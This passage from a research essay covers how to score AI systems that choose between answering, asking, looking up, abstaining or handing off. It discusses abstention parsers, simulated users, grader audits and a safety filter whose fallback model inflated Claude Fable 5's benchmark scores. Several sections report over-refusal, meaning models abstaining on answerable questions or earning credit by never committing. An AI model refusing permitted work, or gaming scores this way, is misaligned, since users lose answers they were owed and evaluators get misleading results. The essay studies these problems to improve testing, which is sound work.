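\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of right answers accepted}}{\text{share of wrong answers accepted}} .
$$

In the example, the odds rise from 2.33 to $2.33 \times 4.5 = 10.5$, which is a probability of 91%. A check that accepts right and wrong answers equally often multiplies the odds by 1, so it leaves the probability unchanged.

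The formula assumes that, given whether an answer is right or wrong, the checker's errors are independent of the answerer's. This is doubtful when one model does both jobs, since the misconception that produced a wrong answer can also lead the model to accept it. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers in general but 80% of those from the system under test. Its acceptance then raises confidence in an answer from 70% to only 72%. Test authors should therefore measure how often the checker accepts right and wrong answers from the system they are testing.

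Independence also matters when a system runs several checks. A second independent check of the same quality would raise the 91% to about 98%. But Aksu proves that no series of checks on the same evidence can beat the best single decision from that evidence. Rereading a web page therefore adds little, while checking a different source might add a lot. A scorer that credits every check would give both the same credit.

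In Aksu's basic design, a system tries again when a check rejects its answer. The check in the example accepts 69% of attempts, so with unlimited retries the system makes about 1.45 attempts on average, and its expected score rises from 0.47 to 0.68 points. These figures are realistic only if each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, but a system that lacks the relevant fact will usually keep giving wrong answers.

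### Separating what the user knows from what the system can look up

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built an agent called PROUR that decides whether to ask, look something up or act. At each step a language model proposes $K = 5$ guesses at what the user wants. For each guess $k$ it estimates a probability distribution $p_k$ over the agent's next action. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average of these distributions and $H$ the entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. PROUR then computes

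$$
U_{\text{user}} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k), \qquad U_{\text{world}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k).
$$

The first quantity is high when different guesses about the user's goal lead to different actions, and only the user can settle which guess is right. The second is high when the next action would be unclear even if the agent knew the goal.

If a customer asks to move to "a later flight", which could mean this evening or tomorrow, and each meaning points to one particular booking, all the uncertainty is about what the customer wants, so the agent should ask. If the meaning is clear but the ticket may not allow changes, the agent should look up the fare rules. PROUR asks the user when $U_{\text{user}}$ exceeds 0.25, and otherwise looks something up if $U_{\text{world}}$ exceeds 0.20. It checks $U_{\text{user}}$ first because the right thing to look up can depend on what the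 user wants.

The test was τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must leave a database in the correct final state. Of 19,022 steps that the researchers classified, 89.1% concerned information that the agent could look up and 10.9% concerned information that only the user had. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent, the results were:

| Version | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Steps per task |
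|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Can ask only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Can verify only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Choice credit would miss, for example, that the verify-only version completed no more retail tasks than the base agent, despite averaging 8.5 separate verification steps per task. The ask-only version asked roughly two questions per task and did much better in retail, although user-side information was at issue in only a tenth of the steps. The share of steps of each kind is therefore a poor guide to how much each route contributes.

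The balance between verifying and asking also varies between tests. On a newer version of the benchmark with telecom tasks added, verifying alone (26.3%) did slightly better than asking alone (24.8%), and PROUR reached 29.0%. The airline part of the original benchmark has only 50 tasks, so small differences there mean little.

Li, Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on how many times PROUR could assess its uncertainty per task. Average success rose from 18.4% to 29.4% at a limit of 16, but higher limits added expense and slightly lowered success.

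### How much a question contributes

An overall improvement doesn't show which route produced it. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, split the improvement by route. Their method has a model answer a question ten times, then read its own ten answers and decide whether to ask, abstain or answer. They exclude abstentions when they calculate accuracy, so the measure is selective accuracy. An invented set of 100 questions shows how such a split works:

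| What the new method does | Questions | Right before | Right with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 60 | 34 | 36 |
| Asks, then answers | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Abstains | 20 | 2 | Not counted |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 55%, or 44 of the 80 cases left after dropping the 20 abstentions. Dropping them accounts for 7.5 of the 15 points, since the old method was right on 38 of those 80. Asking adds 5 points and better direct answers add 2.5. Strict accuracy, which keeps the abstentions in the total, rises only from 40% to 44%.

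In the experiment, on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, the best version of the method raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 40.1% to 63.8%. Most of that gain came from abstaining. The abstentions were mostly appropriate, because the model's ordinary answers to those questions were right only about 12% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 59.1% to 69.8%, the three routes contributed more evenly.

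Asking often failed to help because the model didn't know the answer even to the clarified question. When Baan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the clarified questions from the start, its accuracy rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%, while Gemini's rose from 59.1% to 68.7%. Even a perfect clarifying question would therefore barely improve Qwen3-8B's accuracy, but a scorer that credits the choice to ask would give the model full marks. Models also explained their inconsistent answers by inventing ambiguities, such as film adaptations that don't exist.

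Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, calculate what a question is worth before asking it. If $G(a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and the assistant's answer is final, the net value of a question is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\text{reply}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[G(a) \mid \text{reply}]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[G(a)] - \text{cost}.
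$$

The assistant should ask a clarifying question when the expected gain in score is greater than the penalty for asking. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user means the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, and a 40% chance that they mean the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, naming Gwenn earns 0.6 on average and asking which film earns 1, so asking adds 0.4 before the penalty is subtracted.

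A question can reduce uncertainty without improving the answer. Suppose the assistant also can't tell whether the user is writing a quiz or an essay, and both are equally likely. Asking about that would remove slightly more uncertainty than asking about the film, but it would be worthless because the actor's name is the same either way.

In the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and the same word budget, a version that sought information for its own sake asked 9.1 questions per conversation and scored 0.536 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. The version that used the formula asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553. When users could correct a wrong answer, the formula version needed 3.9 questions and corrections in total, because answering first and waiting for a correction often took less effort than asking.

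These questions brought modest gains. Answering at once scored 0.495, and a setting with about two questions per conversation scored 0.537. Answering at once is better than that setting if the penalty for each question is more than about 0.022 points. To address the choice of penalty, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues plot correctness minus the total penalty over a range of penalty sizes. Their method scored higher than the alternatives over most of the range.

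They also found that a model could score well without asking. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question with a list of four productions and their actors. With some reasoning enabled, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that could ask, because the grader didn't penalize length or irrelevant interpretations. Such a list is usually fine for a film question, but an agent that has to book one flight can't hedge this way, so a test of clarification should include tasks that require a single action.

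### What happens if the system is still unsure

A system can keep checking or waiting until it runs out of time. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, studied this in a traffic simulation. Cars receive reports of hazards ahead, some from attackers who hide real hazards or invent new ones. Each car weighs a report by its age and by the sender's trustworthiness and distance from the hazard. If the reports don't clearly show whether there is a hazard, the car waits for more. A car that is still unsure when it reaches the hazard follows a fixed rule.

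The study compared three such rules with a forced choice, which uses the same evidence but decides as soon as a report is available:

| Rule for unsure cars | Missed hazards per 1,000 encounters | Unnecessary detours per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Follow the best guess | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Always take a detour | 84.5 | 123.2 |
| No waiting (forced choice) | 100.1 | 94.8 |

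Waiting and then following the best guess reduced both kinds of error, missed hazards and detours, in all 43 test conditions. The benefit came from deciding later with more evidence. Cars that stayed unsure and did nothing missed 36.8 more hazards per 1,000 encounters than cars that had to choose at once. They also made 28.9 fewer detours, but that trade is worthwhile only if a detour is at least 1.3 times as bad as a missed hazard.

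The usual error rate counts only firm decisions, as selective accuracy does, so it would have hidden this problem. Abasıkeleş-Turgut therefore reports the error rate alongside the missed hazards and detours. The simulation used perfect radio reception and a single street grid, so the exact numbers may not apply to real roads. Waiting also helps only when more evidence will arrive.

For a test of language models, the equivalent is a turn limit and a stated default for each item that allows asking or verifying. If the parent in the drug-dose example never supplies the child's weight, the assistant should end by saying that it can't give a dose and that a pharmacist can help. If a user doesn't answer whether they want a table at 7:00 or 7:15, booking one of them may be the better default. The scorer then judges how the item ended, so a system can't earn credit with a question it leaves open.

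### Simulated users

Most tests of asking use a language model as the user, which may be much easier to deal with than a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative and tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers without being asked.

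This can distort a score for asking in two directions. A simulated user who always replies fully and patiently makes each question look more useful than it would be in practice. One who volunteers every detail at the start makes questions unnecessary, so the test may not detect an agent that never asks.

The choice of simulated user also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. The difference between simulated and human users also depends on the task. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, but with only 39.0% on tasks where three of the five had succeeded. Selecting tasks based on so few runs probably explains some of the first gap, but it wouldn't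 explain the second.

Checks of individual replies can miss these problems. Reviewers of *AppWorld-UL* found only 4 incorrect replies among 312 from its simulated user. This shows the replies were reasonable given what the simulated user knew, but a real user might not have that information or might not bother to reply. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated people knew more than they should have.

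Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their simulated user and real people agreed on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations, or 81%. But both accepted most answers, so kappa is only about 0.37, and the simulated user accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected. Their method still did well when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." Adding a run like this to a test takes little effort, though a small sample of conversations with real people would be better evidence.

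The outcome measure needs checking even with real users. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues said that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. The benchmark's single pass-or-fail mark doesn't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal.

### Human reviewers

Giving every permitted hand-off a full point assumes that the reviewer is always right and that review takes no resources. Under the scoring used earlier (1 for right, -1 for wrong), handing off then scores at least as well as answering at any level of confidence. If the test deducts 0.3 points for each hand-off to a perfect reviewer, handing off has a higher expected score than answering only when the system's confidence is below 85%. If the reviewer is right 85% of the time and the deduction is the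 same, the threshold falls to 70%.

People disagree about what a good answer is. In the study by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, eight annotators each judged the same ten conversations and disagreed on four of them, splitting evenly on one. They were judging whether an answer would have satisfied them, which is easier than finding the answer to a difficult case.

When a person reviews the system's proposed answer, the odds formula applies to the person's approval. If a busy reviewer approves 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, approval raises confidence from 70% to only about 79%. The independence assumption is again doubtful, because a fluent explanation that led the system to a wrong answer may also mislead the reviewer.

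A test's author can measure this by giving reviewers a sample of the handed-off items, including the system's message, and scoring what they decide. The sample should reflect the reviewers' normal workload. A reviewer who sees ten cases a day may catch errors that the same person would miss among 300, and a system that hands off more items makes such misses more likely.

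## Offering the routes and recording which one the system took

The wording that tells the system what it may do and the rule that turns each reply into a recorded route can each change a route score without anyone noticing, even though neither is part of the scoring formula. In the studies below, changing either one moved some models' results by more than 20 points.

### Telling the system what it may do

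Some models abstain only when the prompt mentions it. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of maths and commonsense questions. The model answered every question when the prompt did not mention abstaining. When the prompt encouraged it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 91% of the school arithmetic questions and 72% of the competition problems. A prompt that doesn't mention abstaining can show whether a system abstains unprompted, but not whether it can recognize a question it should decline.

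A test can also list abstention among the answers without explaining it. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) does this in MedAbstain, a test built from medical exam questions. Each question has four versions: the original, the original with an extra option to abstain, a version without its most informative fact, and a version with both changes. The instructions are to choose the correct option, with no mention of abstaining.

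The researchers measured uncertainty by how many options a model had to keep for the right one to be among them 90% of the time. For most models, the extra option raised this number more than the missing fact did. Phi-4's number, for example, rose from 3.4 to 4.3 with the extra option and to 4.0 with the fact missing. Part of the increase from the extra option is mechanical, because a longer list gives a model more options to keep. GPT-4.1-nano's number rose by exactly one, from 5.71 to 6.71, apparently because it kept every option both times.

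Abstention rates are easier to interpret. These are for one of the two question sets, with step-by-step reasoning and no worked examples:

| Model | Abstains with all facts present | Abstains with the key fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 33.7% |
| Phi-4 | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |

The missing fact added less than ten points for each model, while the models differed from one another by more than 50 points. Qwen2.5-7B also abstained on many questions it could have answered. Its accuracy on the complete questions fell from 46% to 25% when it had the option to abstain.

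The zero for GPT-4.1 needs checking against the raw replies, because all four GPT models in the study have a rate of exactly 0% in every setting on this question set. GPT-4o-mini's step-by-step results without worked examples are also identical to four decimal places with and without the key fact, which suggests a recording error.

Removing a fact from a question didn't always make abstaining right, either. Human reviewers judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 altered questions. The Qwen models under review abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. So 71% of their abstentions were right, but they abstained on only 13% of the questions where they should have.

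Kim and Jung (2026) tested more explicit wording in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (multiple-choice question answering). They took 1,118 maths questions, deleted the correct option from each, and let models choose one of the others or reply ABSTAIN. They had first dropped 119 questions, 72 of them because another option might also be correct. In every prompt, they told the models that a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0.

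The prompts then differed in one instruction. It told the model to maximize its expected score, to abstain if unsure, or to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows how often models picked a wrong option on questions they had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test:

| Model | Maximize the score | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
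| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Describing the exact situation worked best for all six models that Kim and Jung compared in this way. "Unsure" describes the situation poorly because a model can be quite sure of an answer that isn't on the list. In one case, GPT-5-mini correctly calculated a sum of about 1.582 and then chose 1.618 as the closest option.

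Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points changed each model's rate by less than two percentage points. But a correct answer earned 4 points, so the increase only raised the confidence needed to justify answering from 11% to 33%. A model that suspects a misprint, but gives the closest option a 40% chance of being marked correct, should guess at any of these penalties. This result is therefore weaker evidence that models ignore penalties than the earlier test with a 100-point penalty.

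Kim and Jung used a different prompt, without ABSTAIN, for the intact questions, so their results can't show how often the most effective instruction leads to needless abstention. A route test should give every item the same prompt, because a prompt that mentions abstaining only when it is correct reveals the label.

For a test with all five routes, the prompt could be: "You may answer, look something up, ask the user a question, pass the case to a colleague, or say that you can't answer. A wrong answer loses one point." The author should also run a sample of items with a second wording. If two systems rank differently under the two wordings, the test isn't evidence that one has better judgment.

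### Recording one outcome for each reply

Huang and colleagues give unusually careful rules for recording replies. Their method, REIN, trains a model to assess its own reasoning and then either answer or say "I don't know". A parser, a program that extracts the result from a reply, reads only the section marked as the final answer, so doubts expressed in the reasoning don't count as an abstention. It records each reply as an answer, an abstention or an invalid output. The output is invalid if the answer is missing, if there are several conflicting answers, or if an answer is mixed with an abstention. The researchers fixed the parser before the evaluation and gave it no access to the correct answers.

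A test with five routes needs at least six outcomes, one for each route plus "invalid". A working procedure is:

1. Save the full reply, the log of tool calls and the reason the run ended.
2. Ask for the result in a fixed place, such as a last line that begins with "Final:". Take lookups and hand-offs from the tool log, because a system can write that it has told a manager when it hasn't.
3. Write rules for mixed replies and try them on practice items.
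4. Freeze the parser, then run every system through it.
5. Report invalid outputs and technical failures separately from abstentions.

Five invented replies to the question "When did the Suez Canal open?" show why mixed replies need a rule. The correct answer is 1869. The columns compare REIN's rules with two simpler ones, which take either the first answer or the last statement in the final line:

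| Reply | REIN's rules | First answer | Last statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Final: Probably 1869." | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| "Final: 1869. I'm not sure." | Invalid | Answer | Abstention |
| "Final: I can't answer that. It was 1869." | Invalid | Answer | Answer |
| "It may have been 1869. Final: I don't know." | Abstention | Abstention | Abstention |
| "It was 1869, because" (the reply ends there) | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

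Kim and Jung use a form of the last-statement rule. If a reply contains several marked answers, their parser takes the last one, because a model may correct itself. That is sensible for multiple-choice labels but risky for free text. Suppose a question has no correct answer and a system replies with an invented date followed by "I'm not sure". The last-statement rule would give it full credit for abstaining, even though the user received a false date.

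A reply that contains a definite answer should therefore never count as an abstention. It is less clear whether to record the second reply as an answer or as invalid. REIN's rules give it no credit even though the date is right. For a chat assistant, recording it as an answer is fairer, because the user gets a usable date and a warning.

In REIN's main test, 53 of 3,220 replies (1.65%) contradicted themselves in some way, and three ways of treating them changed the main results by less than one point. Mixed replies may therefore be too rare to matter much, but allowed-route correctness is more sensitive to how they are treated than REIN's measures are. Coverage counts an abstention and an invalid output the same way, because neither is an answer. Allowed-route correctness can give the abstention a full point but must give the invalid output zero.

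Abstentions and invalid replies are easy to merge by accident. One of REIN's tables lists 262 replies as "I don't know", although the model explicitly abstained only 236 times. The difference of 26 matches the number of contradictory replies that the rules treat as invalid. If a route score used that table, about a tenth of the abstentions it counted would be malformed replies.

A parser can also be too strict about format. When Kim and Jung accepted only replies in the exact format they had requested, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the original questions fell from 95.3% to 70.9%, and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 78.1% to 47.0%. The other four models' accuracy didn't change. The strict results alone would make GPT-4.1-mini look much worse at maths than it is.

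Dropping invalid replies from the total can inflate the abstention rate. Kim and Jung report that Qwen3-8B abstained on 89% of the questions with no correct option, but this counts only the 76.9% of its replies that were complete and readable. Counting all replies, the rate was about 68%. Moon also found that the way researchers code abstentions can change a study's conclusions, so a report should include the score under at least one alternative rule.

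### Abstentions the model did not choose

A parser records what the whole system returned, which may differ from what the model chose. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed 293 claims through an automated fact-checker. A language model reads the evidence and gives a verdict. Validation rules then replace the verdict with "not enough information" if the rest of the model's reply doesn't support it.

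One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because there was no supporting passage, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information". The final record therefore shows an abstention instead of a labeling error.

The researchers examined 33 wrong abstentions in which the model had received all the reference evidence and the claim was clearly true or false. The model declined to decide in 15 of them. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but the rules overturned it.

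On AVeriTeC, a set of 100 real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. Most of the drop came from a rule for claims about what somebody said. Across all three sets of claims, this rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It was also wrongly applied to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because it treated "states" as a verb of speech.

Chance variation between runs can't explain the six-point loss, because both accuracy figures come from the same saved replies. The loss might differ on new claims, since the team had used these while developing the system. The loss also depends on the model. When ten models judged the same evidence under an earlier version of the rules, they wrongly abstained 476 times on claims that were clearly true or false, and the rules caused only 85 of those abstentions.

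An evaluator should therefore save the verdict before and after each rule. The system should be scored on the final verdict, because users receive it, but the original verdict is better evidence about the model. Timeouts and unreadable replies aren't abstentions in either case. Pavlíček and colleagues score them as errors and report them separately.

### Refusals by a safety filter

The same problem arises on a larger scale when a developer puts a safety filter in front of a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes the trouble testers had with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that June. A filter screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology and kept flagged prompts from reaching the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. The coding app Claude Code recorded the switch in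 a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's for Fable 5's. The API, which most testers used, refused flagged prompts unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

The testing company Vals AI published scores with and without the fallback. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score.

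A tester could also exclude the blocked questions. The two published scores imply that the filter blocked between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, so Fable 5's accuracy on the rest would be between 89% and 100%.

| Treatment of blocked questions | GPQA Diamond score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 93.18% | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together |
| Failure | 55.56% | Fable 5 as users get it without a fallback |
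| Exclusion | 89% to 100% (inferred) | Fable 5 on the questions it received |

Counting refusals as failures suits a buyer who will use the model without a fallback, while the fallback score suits one who will use both models, provided the tester names both. Exclusion comes closest to measuring the model's own ability, but the remaining questions may be easier or cover fewer subjects, so other models have to be scored on the same questions. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, includes this comparison. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a switch, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 on the same tasks.

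An overall average can hide the effect. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's combined index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists four benchmarks that the fallback mainly affected, including GPQA and the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Testers have continued to report both versions of the score for later models. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, which helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. The difference is 16 tasks, so the other seven had failed even with help.

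A refusal can also come partway through a task. LatchBio found that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had already run four commands. A parser that checks for any sign of work would record an attempt, while one that checks only the end would record a refusal. The evaluator should record the refusal as the outcome and keep the partial work in the log.

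Filters also change while the model's name stays the same. After Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter, Mercor measured a score of 54.8% on its software benchmark, roughly ten points below the June result. An evaluator should record the test date and which model produced each reply.

When a route score covers the whole system, blocking a question whose only allowed route is answering counts as a false refusal and earns zero. If the question allows abstaining, the refusal can earn the point, but it isn't evidence of the model's judgment if the filter acted before the model received the question. A separate "blocked by filter" label lets readers exclude those points.

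### Auditing the automatic grader

The evaluator can estimate the parser's errors by having people label a sample of replies. A simple random sample is inefficient if one outcome is rare, so it is better to sample separately from the replies the parser assigned to each outcome. At least two people should label the sampled replies without seeing the parser's decision or the system's name.

Suppose a parser has sorted 1,000 replies, and reviewers check 220 of them for abstentions:

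| Parser's record | All replies | Checked | Abstentions among those checked | Estimated abstentions among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 200 | 100 | 95 | 190 |
| Answer | 780 | 100 | 4 | 31 |
| Invalid | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The parser's precision is 95%, so 95% of the abstentions it recorded were real. Its recall, the share of real abstentions it found, is 190 out of 231, or 82%. Calculating recall directly from the checked replies would give 87%, which is too high because the reviewers checked a much smaller share of the recorded answers than of the recorded abstentions. If every missed abstention was on an item that allows abstaining, the system lost about four points of allowed-route correctness.

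Most of the uncertainty comes from the recorded answers, so extra checking is most useful there. Finding four abstentions among 100 replies is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 10%, or 12 to 77 abstentions among the 780. The 71% precision in the MedAbstain review rests on only seven abstentions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 92%.

Huang and colleagues audited their parser on replies that people had labeled as abstentions, and it recognized between 96.5% and 100% of them, depending on the phrase. This is good evidence that the parser seldom misses those phrases, but it doesn't show how often it records an abstention that isn't there. An audit needs both figures for each system, since the strict parser in Kim and Jung's study badly misjudged two models but left four unaffected.

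Reviewers can use the same sample to test the content checks by judging whether each answer is correct and whether each clarifying question asks for the missing detail. If the evaluator changes the parser because of the audit, they have to run the new version on every system's replies. They then need a fresh sample to measure the new parser's errors, because the changes were designed to fix the mistakes found in the old sample.

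## Checking that the score was not earned by never committing

System S earned 30 of its 81 points in the 100-item test without giving an answer. That is reasonable if a system has to work out which items allow a route other than answering. But if the allowed sets are broad enough, a system can earn these points without reading the questions.

Suppose the test's author also accepts a lookup on the 60 items that allowed only answering, because checking facts seems reasonable. If a lookup still ends the item, a system that always searches and never answers now scores 60 + 20 = 80. S scores 81, and G, which gives 58 correct answers, scores 58.

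### Comparing the score with constant policies

A constant policy takes the same route on every item, so the author can usually calculate its score from the answer key without running a model. Let $s$ be a system's score and $b$ the score of the best constant policy that never answers. A corrected score is then

$$
\frac{s - b}{1 - b},
$$

which is 0 for a system that does no better than that policy and 1 for a perfect system. With the original labels, always abstaining and always verifying each score 20, so $b$ is 0.20. With the generous labels, $b$ is 0.80.

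| Labels | Best non-answering policy | G | G corrected | S | S corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 58 | 48% | 81 | 76% |
| Lookups also allowed on the 60 answer-only items | 80 | 58 | -110% | 81 | 5% |

S behaves identically in both rows, so its fall from 76% to 5% comes entirely from the labels. S is still useful, since it gives 51 correct answers and the constant policy gives none, but the test can barely distinguish the two policies. The author should restore the stricter labels or credit a lookup only when a correct answer follows it.

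Penalizing errors doesn't help here. A penalty of 1 lowers S to 68 but leaves the system that always verifies at 80, because it never commits to anything that could be wrong.

Content checks help because a constant policy has to pass them with one fixed message. A system that always says "I don't know" passes every abstain-only item if the scorer accepts any refusal, but gets no credit if a refusal must name the missing fact. Similarly, a check on the content of clarifying questions catches a system that always replies "Could you tell me more?"

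For the route-only score, the comparison has to include always answering, which scores 80 with the original labels. After correction, S's route-only score of 90 becomes 50% and G's 80 becomes zero.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. For 81 successes out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 87%. After correction, it is 65% to 84% with the original labels and -39% to 37% with the generous ones.

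### Published tests where abstaining scores well

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang, 2026) tested systems that search a collection of documents and then answer or abstain. Each question had a twin for which the deciding evidence had been removed from the collection. A system earned a point for answering the original correctly or for abstaining on the twin, so a system that always abstained would score 50%. Nine of the eleven baselines scored below that on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

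The table shows two baselines that beat constant abstention, one that didn't, and Certify, the system the paper proposes. Coverage is the share of all questions, both originals and twins, that a system answered. The corrected scores are calculated from the results.

| System | 2Wiki: coverage | 2Wiki: score | 2Wiki: corrected | MuSiQue: coverage | MuSiQue: score | MuSiQue: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
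| HALT | 6.6% | 52.0% | 4% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 2% |
| S2G-RAG | 42.3% | 58.8% | 18% | 18.0% | 53.1% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 93.9% | 38.2% | -24% | 86.0% | 32.1% | -36% |
| Certify | 44.3% | 78.7% | 57% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 21% |

HALT came second among the baselines on both sets while hardly answering anything. The experiment used an adapted version that abstained if its checker never accepted the evidence, so the result isn't a fair verdict on HALT itself. It does show that ranking by this score can favor a system that rarely answers.

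A score below constant abstention also needs careful interpretation, as Search-R1 shows. It correctly answered about 46% of MuSiQue's answerable questions, compared with 28% for Certify. Its score is low because it answered 82% of the unanswerable twins, which make up half the test. Zhang calculates that Certify overtakes Search-R1 on MuSiQue only if at least 19% of the questions are unanswerable. A deployer who expects fewer than that might reasonably prefer Search-R1.

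Leaving constant abstention out of a comparison can also make an adaptive method look more promising than it is. *RouteAudit* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that decide which automatic checkers to call before answering a school maths problem. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each call carries a penalty. One analysis covered 28 settings, combining four setups with seven penalty levels.

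In 12 of those settings, a call deducted at least as many points as a correct answer earned. Calling a checker that leads to the right answer 90% of the time then earns 0.9 - 1 = -0.1 points at best, while abstaining earns zero. The analysis had left constant abstention out of the fixed policies but allowed an ideal decision-maker to abstain. The ideal decision-maker therefore seemed to gain from judging each problem separately, although it abstained every time. Once Hu and colleagues added constant abstention to the fixed policies, the apparent gain disappeared in all 12 settings.

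The comparison should also include policies that do the same work on every problem. In three of the four setups, always calling the same single checker matched the accuracy of calling every checker, with 50% to 67% fewer calls. In two setups, the best trained program had learned to make the same call every time, so its savings did not come from adapting to the problem.

A system can also avoid many errors by rarely answering. Helwig tested a database assistant on real-world databases after replacing every table and column name with a meaningless code. A language model that answered all 379 questions made 347 errors, while the assistant made 17, avoiding about 95% of them. But the assistant answered only 21 questions and got four right, while the model got 32 right. Refusing every question would have avoided all the errors, and the assistant did refuse every question when they came with hints.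 Helwig acknowledges that the assistant's value under these conditions lies in refusing.

### The route confusion matrix

A route confusion matrix compares what each item allowed with what the system did. The rows are allowed sets, since an item can permit several routes. Splitting the answers into right and wrong ones makes the matrix more useful. For S, with the original labels, it is:

| Allowed set | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained | Verified |
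|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (60 items) | 46 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Abstain only (20 items) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Answer or verify (20 items) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

S gave 13 wrong answers. Answering was allowed on nine of these questions, so S needed better knowledge or a lookup. It should have abstained on the other four. The six abstentions in the top row are false refusals. A constant policy is easy to spot in such a matrix because it always uses the same route.

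Helwig reports a matrix of this kind for the database assistant. On 146 questions about six databases, the assistant answered 66 and got 57 of those right. In one run on these questions, it took the expected route 136 times. A matrix of routes alone can't reveal all the wrong answers, because the assistant may correctly decide to answer and then query the wrong column.

These results are weak evidence about the assistant. Helwig built it, wrote the questions, made up the data, and developed some of its warning rules on the same questions. Stored replies from previous runs had inflated an earlier score of 143 out of 146. The paper treats this part as suggestive and bases its main claims on public databases.

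A better test used Spider, a public collection of database questions. The assistant recorded the query it had written even when it didn't deliver the result, so Helwig could check what each decision withheld:

| Route taken | Questions | Query was right | Query was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 640 | 550 | 90 |
| Ask to confirm first | 283 | about 116 | about 167 |
| Refuse | 159 | 1 | 158 |

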